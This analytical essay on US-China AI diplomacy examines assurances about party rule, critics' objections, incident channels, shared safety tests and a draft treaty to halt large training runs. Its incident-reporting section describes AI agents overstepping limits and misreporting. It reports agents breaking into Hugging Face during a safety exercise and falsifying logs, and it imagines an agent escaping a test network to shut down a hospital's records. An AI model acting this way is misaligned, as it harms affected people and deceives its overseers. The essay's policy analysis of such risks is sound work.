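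Accepting the party's legitimacy could also create difficulties over Taiwan. In one of the papers RAND commissioned, Jie Dalei of Peking University describes unification with Taiwan as tied to the party's legitimacy. In another, Feng Zhang says much the same of China's claims in the South China Sea. If Washington accepted the party's legitimacy in general terms, Chinese diplomats could argue that arms sales to Taiwan contradicted that position. A promise not to seek regime change would be safer in this respect, because it would restrict US actions against the party without addressing the party's claims.

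### What an assurance can and cannot do

The case for acceptance depends on how a promise changes Beijing's calculations, and a small model helps to show this. Suppose that a limit on AI brings a government a safety benefit, B. Let s be the chance, in that government's own estimate, that its rival will use the restraint to undermine it, and let L be the loss if that happens. The government accepts the limit only if

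B > s × L.

Suppose the limit's benefit to the Chinese government, B, is 5 and the possible loss, L, is 100 in the same units. The limit is then worth accepting only if the chance of that loss, s, is below 5%. If Beijing puts the chance at 20%, its expected loss is 20, so it refuses. If an American promise to leave the party alone lowers the chance to 3%, the expected loss falls to 3 and Beijing accepts the same terms, for a net gain of 2.

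A promise to accept party rule works only if Beijing believes it. Suppose that s would be 2% if the promise were sincere and 20% if it were not. A Chinese leader who thought the two equally likely would put s at 11% and still refuse. Because the possible loss is the end of party rule, he would have to be more than 83% sure that the United States was sincere before accepting the limit.

The size of the possible loss, L, matters as much as how likely party leaders think Washington is to exploit their restraint, s. If they put L at 1,000, s must be below 0.5%, and a speech in Washington seems unlikely to make them that confident. For a commitment that is easy to honour, such as a dialogue or the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, L may be only 10. Beijing could then accept even if it put s at nearly 50%. This fits the record from 2024 to 2026, when Beijing made modest commitments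 on AI without a firm pledge about its political system. Assurances therefore matter most for agreements between these extremes, where the limits are strict enough to worry Beijing but not so strict that failure could be fatal.

An agreement could also satisfy the inequality without mentioning legitimacy. Inspections that would expose American cheating early reduce s, and a limit that China could abandon quickly reduces L. Another of the RAND recommendations, that each side accept the other's nuclear deterrent and forgo technologies that threaten it, might also reduce L, since a China with secure nuclear weapons would be harder to overthrow even if it fell behind in AI.

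A promise from Washington can change Beijing's beliefs about US intentions only if a hostile US government would be less likely to make it. A president can renounce regime change in a private meeting with very little political risk, so one who secretly wanted the party gone might do it too. Publicly accepting the party's legitimacy would bring fierce criticism at home, which is a reason to avoid it but might also make it convincing. This is the best argument for the RAND wording over the milder alternatives.

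Deep suspicion can defeat even a gesture that requires sacrifice. *China's America Policy*, a 2023 journal article that argues for "wary coexistence", says Chinese governments have long read almost any unwelcome foreign action as an attempt to weaken the regime. The article traces the party's turn towards security after 2010 mainly to fear of unrest at home, and treats the American actions Beijing complains about as contributing factors and excuses. If that is right, Washington controls only part of what drives Beijing's suspicion. It can still avoid making that suspicion worse, as the article recommends.

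*Cum pot SUA și China să evite un conflict militar*, an American analysis adapted by the Romanian news site Digi24, includes the organiser's account of a crisis simulation held in the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a clash between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The Chinese participants concluded that the carrier had moved to where it could attack more safely. Suspicious officials might likewise take an assurance about party rule for an attempt to lull them.

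The inequality applies to Washington too, since China could use American restraint to catch up. On the day Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research arm of China's Ministry of State Security, published a report describing the present as a "strategic stalemate". War on the Rocks' *Lost in Translation* traces the term to Mao Zedong's 1938 lectures on protracted war, in which the weaker side uses a stalemate to build strength for a counteroffensive. Chinese writers also borrow Mao's vocabulary out of habit, so the phrase alone doesn't prove that Beijing has such a plan. But an American negotiator who took the phrase seriously would want an assurance from Beijing as well.

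Mazarr and colleagues also warn that a rising, self-confident power tends to see concessions as recognition of its rightful claims, for which it owes nothing in return. Beijing might accept the recognition and continue as before.

### What Washington has already promised

American officials have already given milder assurances. According to Chinese government accounts, Biden told Xi in a video call in March 2022 that the United States did not aim to change China's system, and he repeated this in Bali that November and in Lima two years later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said publicly in May 2022 that Washington did not seek to transform China's political system.

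Beijing remained wary despite the assurances. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. The following March Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing his country, and he still drew his red lines in Lima. But in those years the two governments also held the Geneva talks and agreed on the nuclear principle. The assurances may have helped with both, though Beijing might have taken such small steps anyway.

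In January 2026, Trump's second administration put the promise in writing. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy says that the goal is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them", and that protecting American interests "does not require regime change or existential struggle". CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that American officials had given similar reassurances in private, but that recent national security and defence strategies had not included them. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’* notes that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China has nearly the same sentence about domination.

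With these words, Washington renounces a goal without saying that the party deserves to rule. They also fit a wider change in American policy. Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026) quotes a promise in the same document that the armed forces will no longer be "distracted by interventionism, endless wars, regime change and nation building". Beijing may find a promise more believable if it follows from a general reluctance to intervene abroad than if it looks like a favour to China.

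Jiang (2026), writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, called the Pentagon's tone far more measured than the administration's usual bravado and singled out the statement that America does not seek to topple China's regime. Chinese diplomats still repeated in May and September that China's path and system are a red line. Either they did not believe the Pentagon, or they wanted a commitment from the president himself, or they repeat the line whatever Washington says. A stronger statement would help much only if they wanted the president's commitment.

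### Congress and the next president

A president who accepted the party's legitimacy could speak only for his own administration. Congress can pass sanctions, pay for broadcasts into China and invite Chinese dissidents to testify, and its members can say what they like about the party. Mazarr and colleagues acknowledge the problem when discussing Taiwan. Several participants at their workshop said that people in China often overestimate how much the White House controls the rest of the American government. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing responded by holding military exercises and cancelling climate talks with the administration.

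Chinese planners also have to allow for the next president, or even the same one, reversing the policy. While he was Trump's Secretary of State, Pompeo called on Americans to empower the Chinese people against the party. Less than six years later, Trump's Pentagon wrote that American interests did not require regime change.

Defenders of assurances can reply that a temporary promise would be enough for Beijing. Mazarr and colleagues propose three-to-five-year arrangements for particular disputes, and an assurance would have to last only as long as the limit it supports. If a new president made regime change a goal, China could stop complying. The president also has to approve covert operations abroad, which party leaders have most reason to fear. Speeches in Congress might annoy Beijing, but they are less dangerous to the party than a covert American effort to overthrow it.

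This reply is convincing for limits that China could drop without lasting harm, such as a ban on AI-assisted cyberattacks in peacetime, but less so for a pause in training the most capable systems. If American companies gained a decisive lead during the pause, China's right to withdraw afterwards would be of little use. The assurance would also have to hold through every American election during the pause.

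## The view that agreements would strengthen the party

Critics of AI agreements with Beijing argue that such deals would help the Communist Party more than they would improve safety. Some want party rule to end, while others take no position on who should govern China but expect Beijing to cheat. Both groups tend to recommend refusing agreements or keeping them small. Effective inspections would satisfy critics who only fear cheating, but those who want party rule to end could object even to an agreement that China kept.

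### Hoping for the end of party rule

Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher made the best-known case for refusing accommodation in their 2024 Foreign Affairs essay *No Substitute for Victory*. They argued that the United States should win its competition with China instead of managing it. They described victory as China's rulers giving up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and the Chinese people looking for a form of government that does not rely on repression. They ruled out "forcible regime change, subversion, or war", but called a freer China, with Taiwan as the example, "the only workable destination".

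In the essay, Pottinger and Gallagher cite the AI dialogue as an example of a poor bargain. Biden sent five cabinet-level officials to China between May and August 2023. In return, they write, he got military talks that Beijing itself had suspended, tentative help against fentanyl, and a dialogue on the responsible use of AI, a technology they said Beijing was already using to spread propaganda among Americans.

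Pottinger and Gallagher's deeper objection is that confidence makes the party more dangerous. In *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, an answer to their critics, they rely on Richard Pipes, a historian who served on Reagan's National Security Council. Pipes argued in 1984 that the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only through failure and worry about its ability to govern, and that security and confidence would make it more aggressive. Pottinger and Gallagher conclude that Washington should "do nothing to strengthen the CCP's power and confidence". Mazarr and colleagues at RAND assume instead that a party which feels safer will behave better. If Pipes's argument also holds for China, an AI agreement could prevent accidents and still make the world more dangerous by making the party more confident.

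Pottinger and Gallagher are open to negotiating eventually. They admire Reagan for negotiating seriously with Moscow after he had rebuilt American strength and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. They do not believe Xi is a leader like Gorbachev, so they would wait for a different one. For AI, this could be a long wait. Observers widely expect Xi to win a fourth term at the 2027 party congress, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, and a full term would last until 2032.

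ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* collects the main replies. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, argued that Beijing would have little reason to hold back if it concluded that Washington sought total victory. He added that the end of communist rule might not make China gentler, since Russia eventually came under Putin's rule after communism fell there. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, both former State Department officials, expected confrontation to strengthen Chinese leaders at home by letting them appeal to nationalism. If they are right, refusing agreements could also help the party stay in power, so critics of agreements have to show that agreements would help it more.

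### Expecting China to cheat

McGuire, the former Biden official, does not ask for the end of party rule. He puts China about eight months behind the United States in AI and sees three ways to make Beijing negotiate seriously. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or tighten the controls until Beijing fears the gap. He prefers tightening them, which he thinks could extend the American lead to 18 to 24 months. In the meantime, he would allow talks limited to safety. He expects that China, if it were that far behind, would accept limits on itself to get limits on the United States.

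His plan would give Beijing conflicting incentives. A wide American lead would make limits on American AI more valuable to China, but it would also make an American breach more dangerous to the party. Party leaders might then ask for stronger assurances about their rule than they do now.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any agreement. They argue that China would want one for two reasons. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while party officials would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else. Dodge and Hochberg recommend that Washington unilaterally deny China chips and chipmaking tools and develop AI as fast as it can.

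Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector would find no change in it. According to a note at the end of their paper, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this passage, and the authors edited it. The argument is stronger against limits on how people use a model than against limits on training, because training takes large numbers of chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want governments to control where chips go, although they concede that enforcement has gaps.

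McGuire thinks Beijing is very unlikely to sign anything that would stop it from catching up, whereas Dodge and Hochberg think it would sign eagerly and then cheat. The commitments of 2024 to 2026 don't show who is right, because they were so loose that Beijing had very little to refuse or violate.

The Human Rights Foundation (2026), an American organisation that works against authoritarian governments, urged "clear-eyed caution" about AI cooperation in July 2026 without opposing it outright. It said that pursuing guardrails must not mean ignoring censorship, surveillance and repression. It also warned against mistaking the lack of visible opposition to AI in China for public consent, because the authorities have silenced the journalists, labour advocates and lawyers who would have objected. The foundation could presumably accept an agreement if American officials kept raising these issues.

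These objections imply that an AI agreement might strengthen the party by raising its status, restraining American officials, or giving China resources. Gains in status or resources would be guarantees in effect, while restraint would be a guarantee in conduct.

### Status

A Chinese citizen who dislikes the party might watch an AI summit on television and conclude that the whole world accepts party rule and that opposition is pointless. An official with doubts about Xi might decide to keep them to himself.

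Beijing stages such scenes carefully. Pottinger and Gallagher write that in June 2023 Xi sat companionably beside Bill Gates, then days later presided from the head of a table with Secretary of State Antony Blinken off to one side. In Shenzhen in November 2026, by contrast, Xi went to the airport to hug Trump, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told him that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. That remark is closer to an endorsement of Xi's rule than any sentence in the two governments' texts on AI.

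But AI played a small part in the Shenzhen display. The Global Times gave Xi's remarks on AI safety one sentence in its report on the meeting, after a passage on narcotics, illegal migrants and telephone fraud. Much more of the report was about how the two leaders were steering the relationship together. If the governments had never discussed AI, Chinese viewers would still have seen the airport welcome and the hug, because trade and Taiwan were reason enough to meet.

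An international AI body might bring the party more status. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg call an opportunity for Beijing "to pose as the architect of governance". American agreements with China would make that role more credible to other governments. Credit abroad might also help the party at home, but Dodge and Hochberg do not try to show that it would.

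To show that agreements would strengthen the party, researchers would have to measure support for it before and after people learned of one. They could show one group of Chinese respondents a report on an AI agreement and another group a report on a trade deal, then compare their answers. Frightened people may not answer honestly, so the researchers might use a list experiment. They would ask some respondents how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and give others the same list plus a fifth statement, such as "the party should go on ruling". If the averages were 2.1 and 2.8, about 70% of respondents would agree with the added statement, though no one would have revealed a personal view. The effect would also have to last, because a rise in approval that faded within a month would do little to secure the party's rule.

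Neither Pottinger and Gallagher nor Dodge and Hochberg offer evidence of this kind. The case that summits help Xi within the party is stronger. The Hindustan Times compares the run-up to the 2027 congress to a campaign season and notes that Xi is still occupied with purges, which gives him a reason to keep relations with Washington calm. That advantage would protect Xi against his colleagues, but it might do nothing to protect the party against the public.

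### Restraint

Officials who want the next round of talks to succeed may delay a sanction, soften a speech or avoid a meeting with a dissident. Pottinger and Gallagher believe that the party wants this kind of restraint most. They say it seeks American silence about its human rights abuses, its aggression towards Taiwan and the West's own beliefs, and takes that silence as a sign that the United States is retreating. They cite the Chinese spy balloon of early 2023, which the administration had planned to let pass overhead without telling the public. They acknowledge press reports that officials kept quiet for another reason, to gather intelligence.

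Officials who had staked their reputations on an AI agreement might also play down evidence that China was breaking it. Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, argues in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* that American policymakers during the Cold War became too invested in the process of arms control and were too slow to reveal its disappointments.

Proving that AI talks caused restraint would require evidence that a measure was ready, that its delay matched the timing of the talks, and that officials cited the talks as the reason. Evidence that similar measures went ahead when no AI talks were due would also help. Reporting from 2025 and 2026 documents several delays, but most of the reasons given have little to do with AI.

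*Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit* (Alper, 2026), a Reuters report from February 2026, revealed the largest group of delayed measures. The administration had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations, limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres, a ban on domestic sales of TP-Link routers, and a bar on Chinese electric trucks and buses. Trump was then due to visit Beijing in April. Two of Alper's sources said that staff in the Commerce Department office that polices foreign technology threats had been told to "focus on Iran and Russia".

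The sources linked these decisions to the trade truce of October 2025, in which China postponed limits on its exports of rare earths, minerals needed for many high-technology goods. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said that China's willingness to use this leverage "ties the president's hands". AI talks are very unlikely to have caused the decisions, because the two governments had held none since 2024 and did not agree to resume them until May.

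Taiwan is the clearest case of restraint that grew with each summit. The administration has held back about $14 billion in arms for the island. Dagens PS's *Trump pausar vapen till Taiwan för 14 miljarder dollar*, a Swedish report that draws on the South China Morning Post, says that the freeze began before the May summit and that Trump once floated delaying the decision until the end of 2028. Buckley and Chang Chien's *Diplomatic gambit* quotes Trump calling the package "a very good negotiating chip". It also reports that senior officials, including Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, conspicuously avoided mentioning Taiwan in public speeches, and that American authorities advised some visiting Taiwanese officials to see less of Washington's research groups.

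After Xi's September visit, analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington could delay the arms sale to Taiwan again because the leaders were due to meet twice more that year. The New Republic's *Trump Team Scrambles to Backpedal on Slip About Arms Sale to China* quotes a letter in which four Republican senators had already objected to withholding weapons for the sake of "diplomatic appearances".

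According to Buckley and Chang Chien, Trump wanted China to press Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil, while Xi could restrict rare earth exports or skip the December summit in Miami. Their account of this bargaining does not involve AI. It still gives the critics some support, because each scheduled meeting gave the administration a reason to wait for the next one, and an AI dialogue with regular sessions would add more meetings. But the administration did not always wait. In December 2025, two months into the trade truce, it went ahead with an $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan.

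The chip restrictions of November 2026 are the one case in which AI talks clearly mattered, and the talks seem to have worked against restraint. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent spent months pushing for action on chips. Advisers who disliked commercial conflict with Beijing slowed him down, as did Trump's courtship of Xi. The administration issued the restrictions on 16 November, hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia. By the newspaper's account, this gave Bessent more leverage in his Shenzhen talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng on the risks of advanced AI. Bessent therefore had a reason to get tougher before the talks.

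Domestic politics also forced the administration to act. A spying scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had caused a public outcry that month. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the administration designed the rule to calm the outcry without antagonising China too much. This reading has some support in the rule's details, which give Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had favoured a softer version, wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, as Wang (2026) notes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*.

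On the same day, Trump publicly defended the delay of another measure. Several departments had been asking for months to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities accuse of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it takes export controls extremely seriously. The decision belonged to the Commerce Department, which had not acted. According to *Mano dura con China, guante blanco con Xi*, a report by the Argentine outlet Perfil, Trump told journalists he did not think one would want to insult China just before arriving. The visit he gave as his reason covered trade, farm exports and Iran as well as AI.

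These cases show that Washington softens measures to protect a summit, but routers, missiles and chips are all policy disputes, so the cases don't show that it has held back a challenge to party rule for the sake of AI talks. Silence about the party's right to govern would be harder to document, and this administration has other reasons for it. The China analyst Scott Kennedy told Garekar that the administration wants to avoid war, keep markets up and make Trump look good. A government with those aims would say little about one-party rule even if AI did not exist.

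The critics reasonably answer that a strict AI agreement would be a far stronger motive than any of these. A president can survive a bad year for farm exports, but he would give up much more to keep Chinese cooperation if he believed it was preventing a catastrophe, and Beijing would know that. Beijing has suspended talks meant to reduce danger when American conduct displeased it, including the military talks that Biden's officials worked to restart. The AI dialogue of 2026 is too limited to test this prediction, because Washington would lose very little if China walked out.

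### Resources

China might also demand chips, technology or weaker export controls in return for promises about AI. More computing power would help the Chinese economy, on which the party's standing partly depends, and could improve the surveillance that limits dissent. There would be strong evidence for this if negotiators tied an export licence or a relaxed rule to an AI commitment and the computing power available to China then grew.

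Washington has made concessions on chips in exchange for money. Perfil recounts that in August 2025 the White House let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for 25%. These sales show that chips can reach China without an AI agreement, since the two governments had no official AI dialogue at the time.

McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose estimates the Hindustan Times cites, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The November rule targets the rented data centres, so a promise not to enforce it could be worth more to Beijing than the ceremony of a summit.

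Beijing is pursuing such relief mainly through the trade truce. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. China's Commerce Ministry protested that the November rule broke understandings between the two leaders, which the Hindustan Times reads as a reference to the truce. On 24 November the ministry nonetheless extended its pause on export limits for gallium, germanium and other critical minerals, days before the pause was due to end.

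An agreement can leave chips out. McGuire wants American negotiators to say at the start that the dialogue does not cover export controls, just as Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons without helping each other build them. Events in Shenzhen suggest that Beijing will accept this when the commitments are modest. The Straits Times reported that, three days after Washington tightened its controls, China promised in its readout to cooperate more on AI. Export controls would be harder to keep out of the talks if the United States wanted China to accept a real limit on its best systems. Beijing could then demand chips in return, and Washington would have to agree or give up the limit.

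Cooperation on safety might also pass knowledge to China even if no chips are sold. Dodge and Hochberg recall President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which offered other countries nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. Some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programmes. The risk in AI depends on what the two sides exchange. Bessent and He planned to discuss standards for testing advanced models. Chinese engineers would learn little about building a stronger model from a test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen, but they could learn a good deal more from a detailed account of how an American company trained its model to refuse the request.

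## The view that AI agreements can leave party rule aside

Many advocates of AI talks with Beijing think negotiators can avoid the question of who should rule China. An AI system that helped terrorists make a pathogen, or hacked into banks without anyone ordering it to, would endanger both countries whatever their governments thought of each other. Each government has its own reason to reduce the danger, so an agreement can address it without mentioning political systems.

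In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) sets out a modest version of this view, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer because it considers this essential to its own security, and the two exchange information that helps both do it better. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. Neither government has to trust the other. American officials can't rely on a Chinese promise to take some risk seriously, but they can often tell from a technical discussion whether the Chinese side has thought hard about it.

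This approach avoids most of the problem of assurance. If the party does only what it would have done anyway, American bad faith can do it almost no harm, so Beijing does not need a pledge about its political system.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, would limit cooperation to AI risks that arise from "shared exposure rather than opposing ideology". Andrade thinks this is practical because only about two dozen organisations in the two countries do the most advanced AI work. He accepts that the governments will keep disagreeing about surveillance and military AI. After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the talks would look for ways to keep AI models away from non-state actors, which is one such shared risk. According to Semafor, American opinion on such talks does not divide neatly between Republicans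 and Democrats.

Whether an agreement can keep AI separate from party rule depends on how much it requires. A promise about nuclear weapons reveals almost nothing about China, but a verified halt to AI training would put American inspectors inside Chinese data centres. Incident reporting and shared tests fall between the two.

### Human control of weapons

The least demanding kind of agreement is a promise that humans will make certain military decisions. The two governments accepted this for nuclear weapons in 2024, and Bessent says their presidents have since extended it to other military decisions.

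A promise that a human will approve any missile launch is hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a rule about who approves a launch exists only in software and in officers' training. Suppose American inspectors watched an exercise in which a Chinese colonel had to turn a key before any missile could launch. They would not know whether engineers could later bypass the key with a software update, or how much the colonel's choice would mean if a computer had told him that enemy missiles were coming and he had two minutes to respond. To learn more, they would have to study the command system itself. Neither country will allow that, because a rival could use the knowledge to disable the system.

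A promise not to let machines launch missiles on their own depends less on verification than it might, because each leader wants control of his own weapons anyway. The Communist Party has an especially strong motive, since it requires the army to obey it, and Xi has said the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its army stopped answering to the party. A machine that could launch missiles on its own would weaken that control. The promise doesn't require China to reveal anything, and the United States gives up only an option it does not want. Neither side has much reason to ask for political terms in return.

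Conventional weapons are a harder case. A drone that must wait for a human's permission is of little use once the enemy jams its radio link, so a government that kept its word could lose to one that did not. Defeat in a war over Taiwan could endanger party rule. Beijing would therefore want evidence that American drones were under the same limits. A promise to respect China's political system would not replace that evidence, because it would not protect Chinese ships.

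In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security in Washington recommend smaller steps. Experts would work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and the two militaries would discuss accidents, such as an AI cyberattack on the wrong target or a collision between a drone ship from each country. Stokes and Remler acknowledge that Beijing has a poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but they consider military AI the most manageable subject because both governments want to avoid a war that neither intended. They expect talks on the misuse of AI to be harder, partly because Beijing uses AI to pursue dissidents around the world. Military talks are easier partly because they leave out how the party treats its opponents.

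### An AI agent in a hospital network

Incident reporting demands more, because a government has to admit that something went wrong. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents without defining an incident. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger was an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. This has already happened elsewhere. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

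Imagine that a company in Shanghai is testing how well an AI agent finds security holes. The agent gets out of its test network, enters the computers of a hospital in Ohio and shuts down the patient records system. The hospital calls the FBI. Investigators trace the traffic to China but cannot tell whether criminals, Chinese intelligence or an accident caused the shutdown.

In Shanghai, the company's engineers notice the traffic and stop the agent. They will tell a regulator only if Chinese rules require it, and Triolo points out that both countries would need such rules before the channel could work. The regulator then compares the case with a threshold the two governments have agreed on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

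Chinese technical staff now send their American counterparts the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used, the passwords it took and instructions for removing it. The FBI passes these to the hospital. The White House also has some reason to believe the attack was an accident, but a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message, so American investigators would have to check the details against the hospital's records. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She says both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

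In the Ohio case, Beijing would reveal that a Chinese company had lost control of its agent, and roughly what the agent could do, but it could keep the model itself secret. It would probably want a promise that Washington would not blacklist the company because of the report. That promise would limit how Washington used the information and would have no bearing on who governs China. Washington would have to make equally embarrassing admissions about American companies.

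The definition of an incident could still bring party rule into an agreement. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese news site and posted a banned account of the Tiananmen killings, Beijing might treat the article itself as the harm. Negotiators could prevent this by defining incidents as unauthorised access or damage to computer systems. The break-in would then count as an incident, whatever the agent had published.

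Secrecy would be harder to deal with. If an AI agent shut down a hospital in Chengdu and censors suppressed the news, Beijing might still report the accident to Washington in confidence. American officials would then know about a danger hidden from the hospital's patients, and they would have to stay silent to keep receiving such reports. Their silence would help the party conceal the accident, even if the agreement did not mention politics.

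### Shared tests and obedient models

Governments could also look for dangerous abilities before anything goes wrong. Sheehan wants the two sides to share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. Laboratories could run an agreed test on their own models, in their own country, and report only the results. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, another Carnegie commentary (Singer, 2026), compares such tests to car crash tests, though Singer warns that AI tests are immature and that models keep changing after release. He is more hopeful than he would have been in 2024 because Chinese researchers now do similar work. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's.

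Andrade proposes three limits for the tests to check: no AI system should modify itself without human approval, help to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. American and Chinese engineers already draft standards together in an international committee. He wants them to agree on how to measure these abilities before governments decide how to respond to the results, as he says happened in commercial aviation.

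Washington's main risk is that China might learn from a test how to build the ability being measured. Sheehan would accept a little of this risk. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even adversaries to adopt it. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, but not share their prompts for extracting sensitive data or their specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. A red team tries to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults.

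Party rule becomes relevant when the two sides share methods of controlling a model's answers. To stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen, developers can collect dangerous questions and train the model to refuse them. Red teams then look for wordings that still get an answer, and the developers add those to the training. A Chinese developer could do the same with questions about Tiananmen. Better methods of making models resist manipulation would therefore also make censorship harder to get around.

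Chinese regulators have already used the same tools for information control and for AI safety. Sheehan writes that Beijing designed its early AI rules to protect its existing controls on information. Regulators later applied those tools to the labelling of AI-generated content, to companion chatbots and to AI agents. Censors could just as easily use methods developed for safety.

The benefit to the party would probably be small, because Chinese models already refuse many political questions. American advice would mostly help close the gaps that persistent users find. Negotiators could avoid even that by sharing tests but withholding methods for training models to refuse. Withholding those methods would also be dangerous, however, because a Chinese model with weak safeguards could help a terrorist anywhere in the world. Sheehan's comparison of safety and capability could also include the gain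 to censors. A filter that recognises only questions about pathogens would help censors little, unlike a general method of making models obey their developers.

### A verified halt

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises American officials to talk with China and accept crisis channels and voluntary norms, but not to sign any binding limits. It gives two historical warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without restriction, the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. The paper argues that an AI treaty would be even harder to enforce, because AI has no equivalent of tonnage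 for inspectors to measure.

Researchers who favour a halt think that computation can serve as that measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence before anyone can do so safely. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the US government's. Their draft measures computation by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval.

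The draft also requires anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a declared facility. In training, 16 of these chips can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not break the ban quickly.

| Part of the draft | What Beijing would have to accept | Bearing on party rule |
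|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Continuous checks, which may include foreign inspectors, cameras and power meters | Inspectors might learn about censorship and police surveillance |
| Research | A ban on work towards superintelligence; Americans could interview Chinese researchers | Officials would gain power over researchers but have to share access to them |
| Whistleblowers | No punishment, and asylum abroad for them and their families | Citizens could report state secrets to foreigners |
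| Inspections of suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year | Limited, because Beijing could veto each inspection |
| Use of force | Possible attacks on AI facilities in a country that tries to build superintelligence | The text forbids using them as a pretext for regime change |

The last provision is the closest any of these designs comes to a written guarantee, but it restricts only the attacks that the treaty allows. An American president could still deny the party's right to rule, and Congress could still fund people who shared that view. But a government that accepted the possibility of foreign strikes on its territory would want to know that the strikes were not meant to overthrow it.

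Without verification, neither side would have much reason to stop. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about a pause, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites his answer as a reason to develop better verification.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips. Three rely on equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but that a determined government could probably evade the equipment until engineers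 make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need much less preparation, but their success depends on how loyal insiders are and how well they lie.

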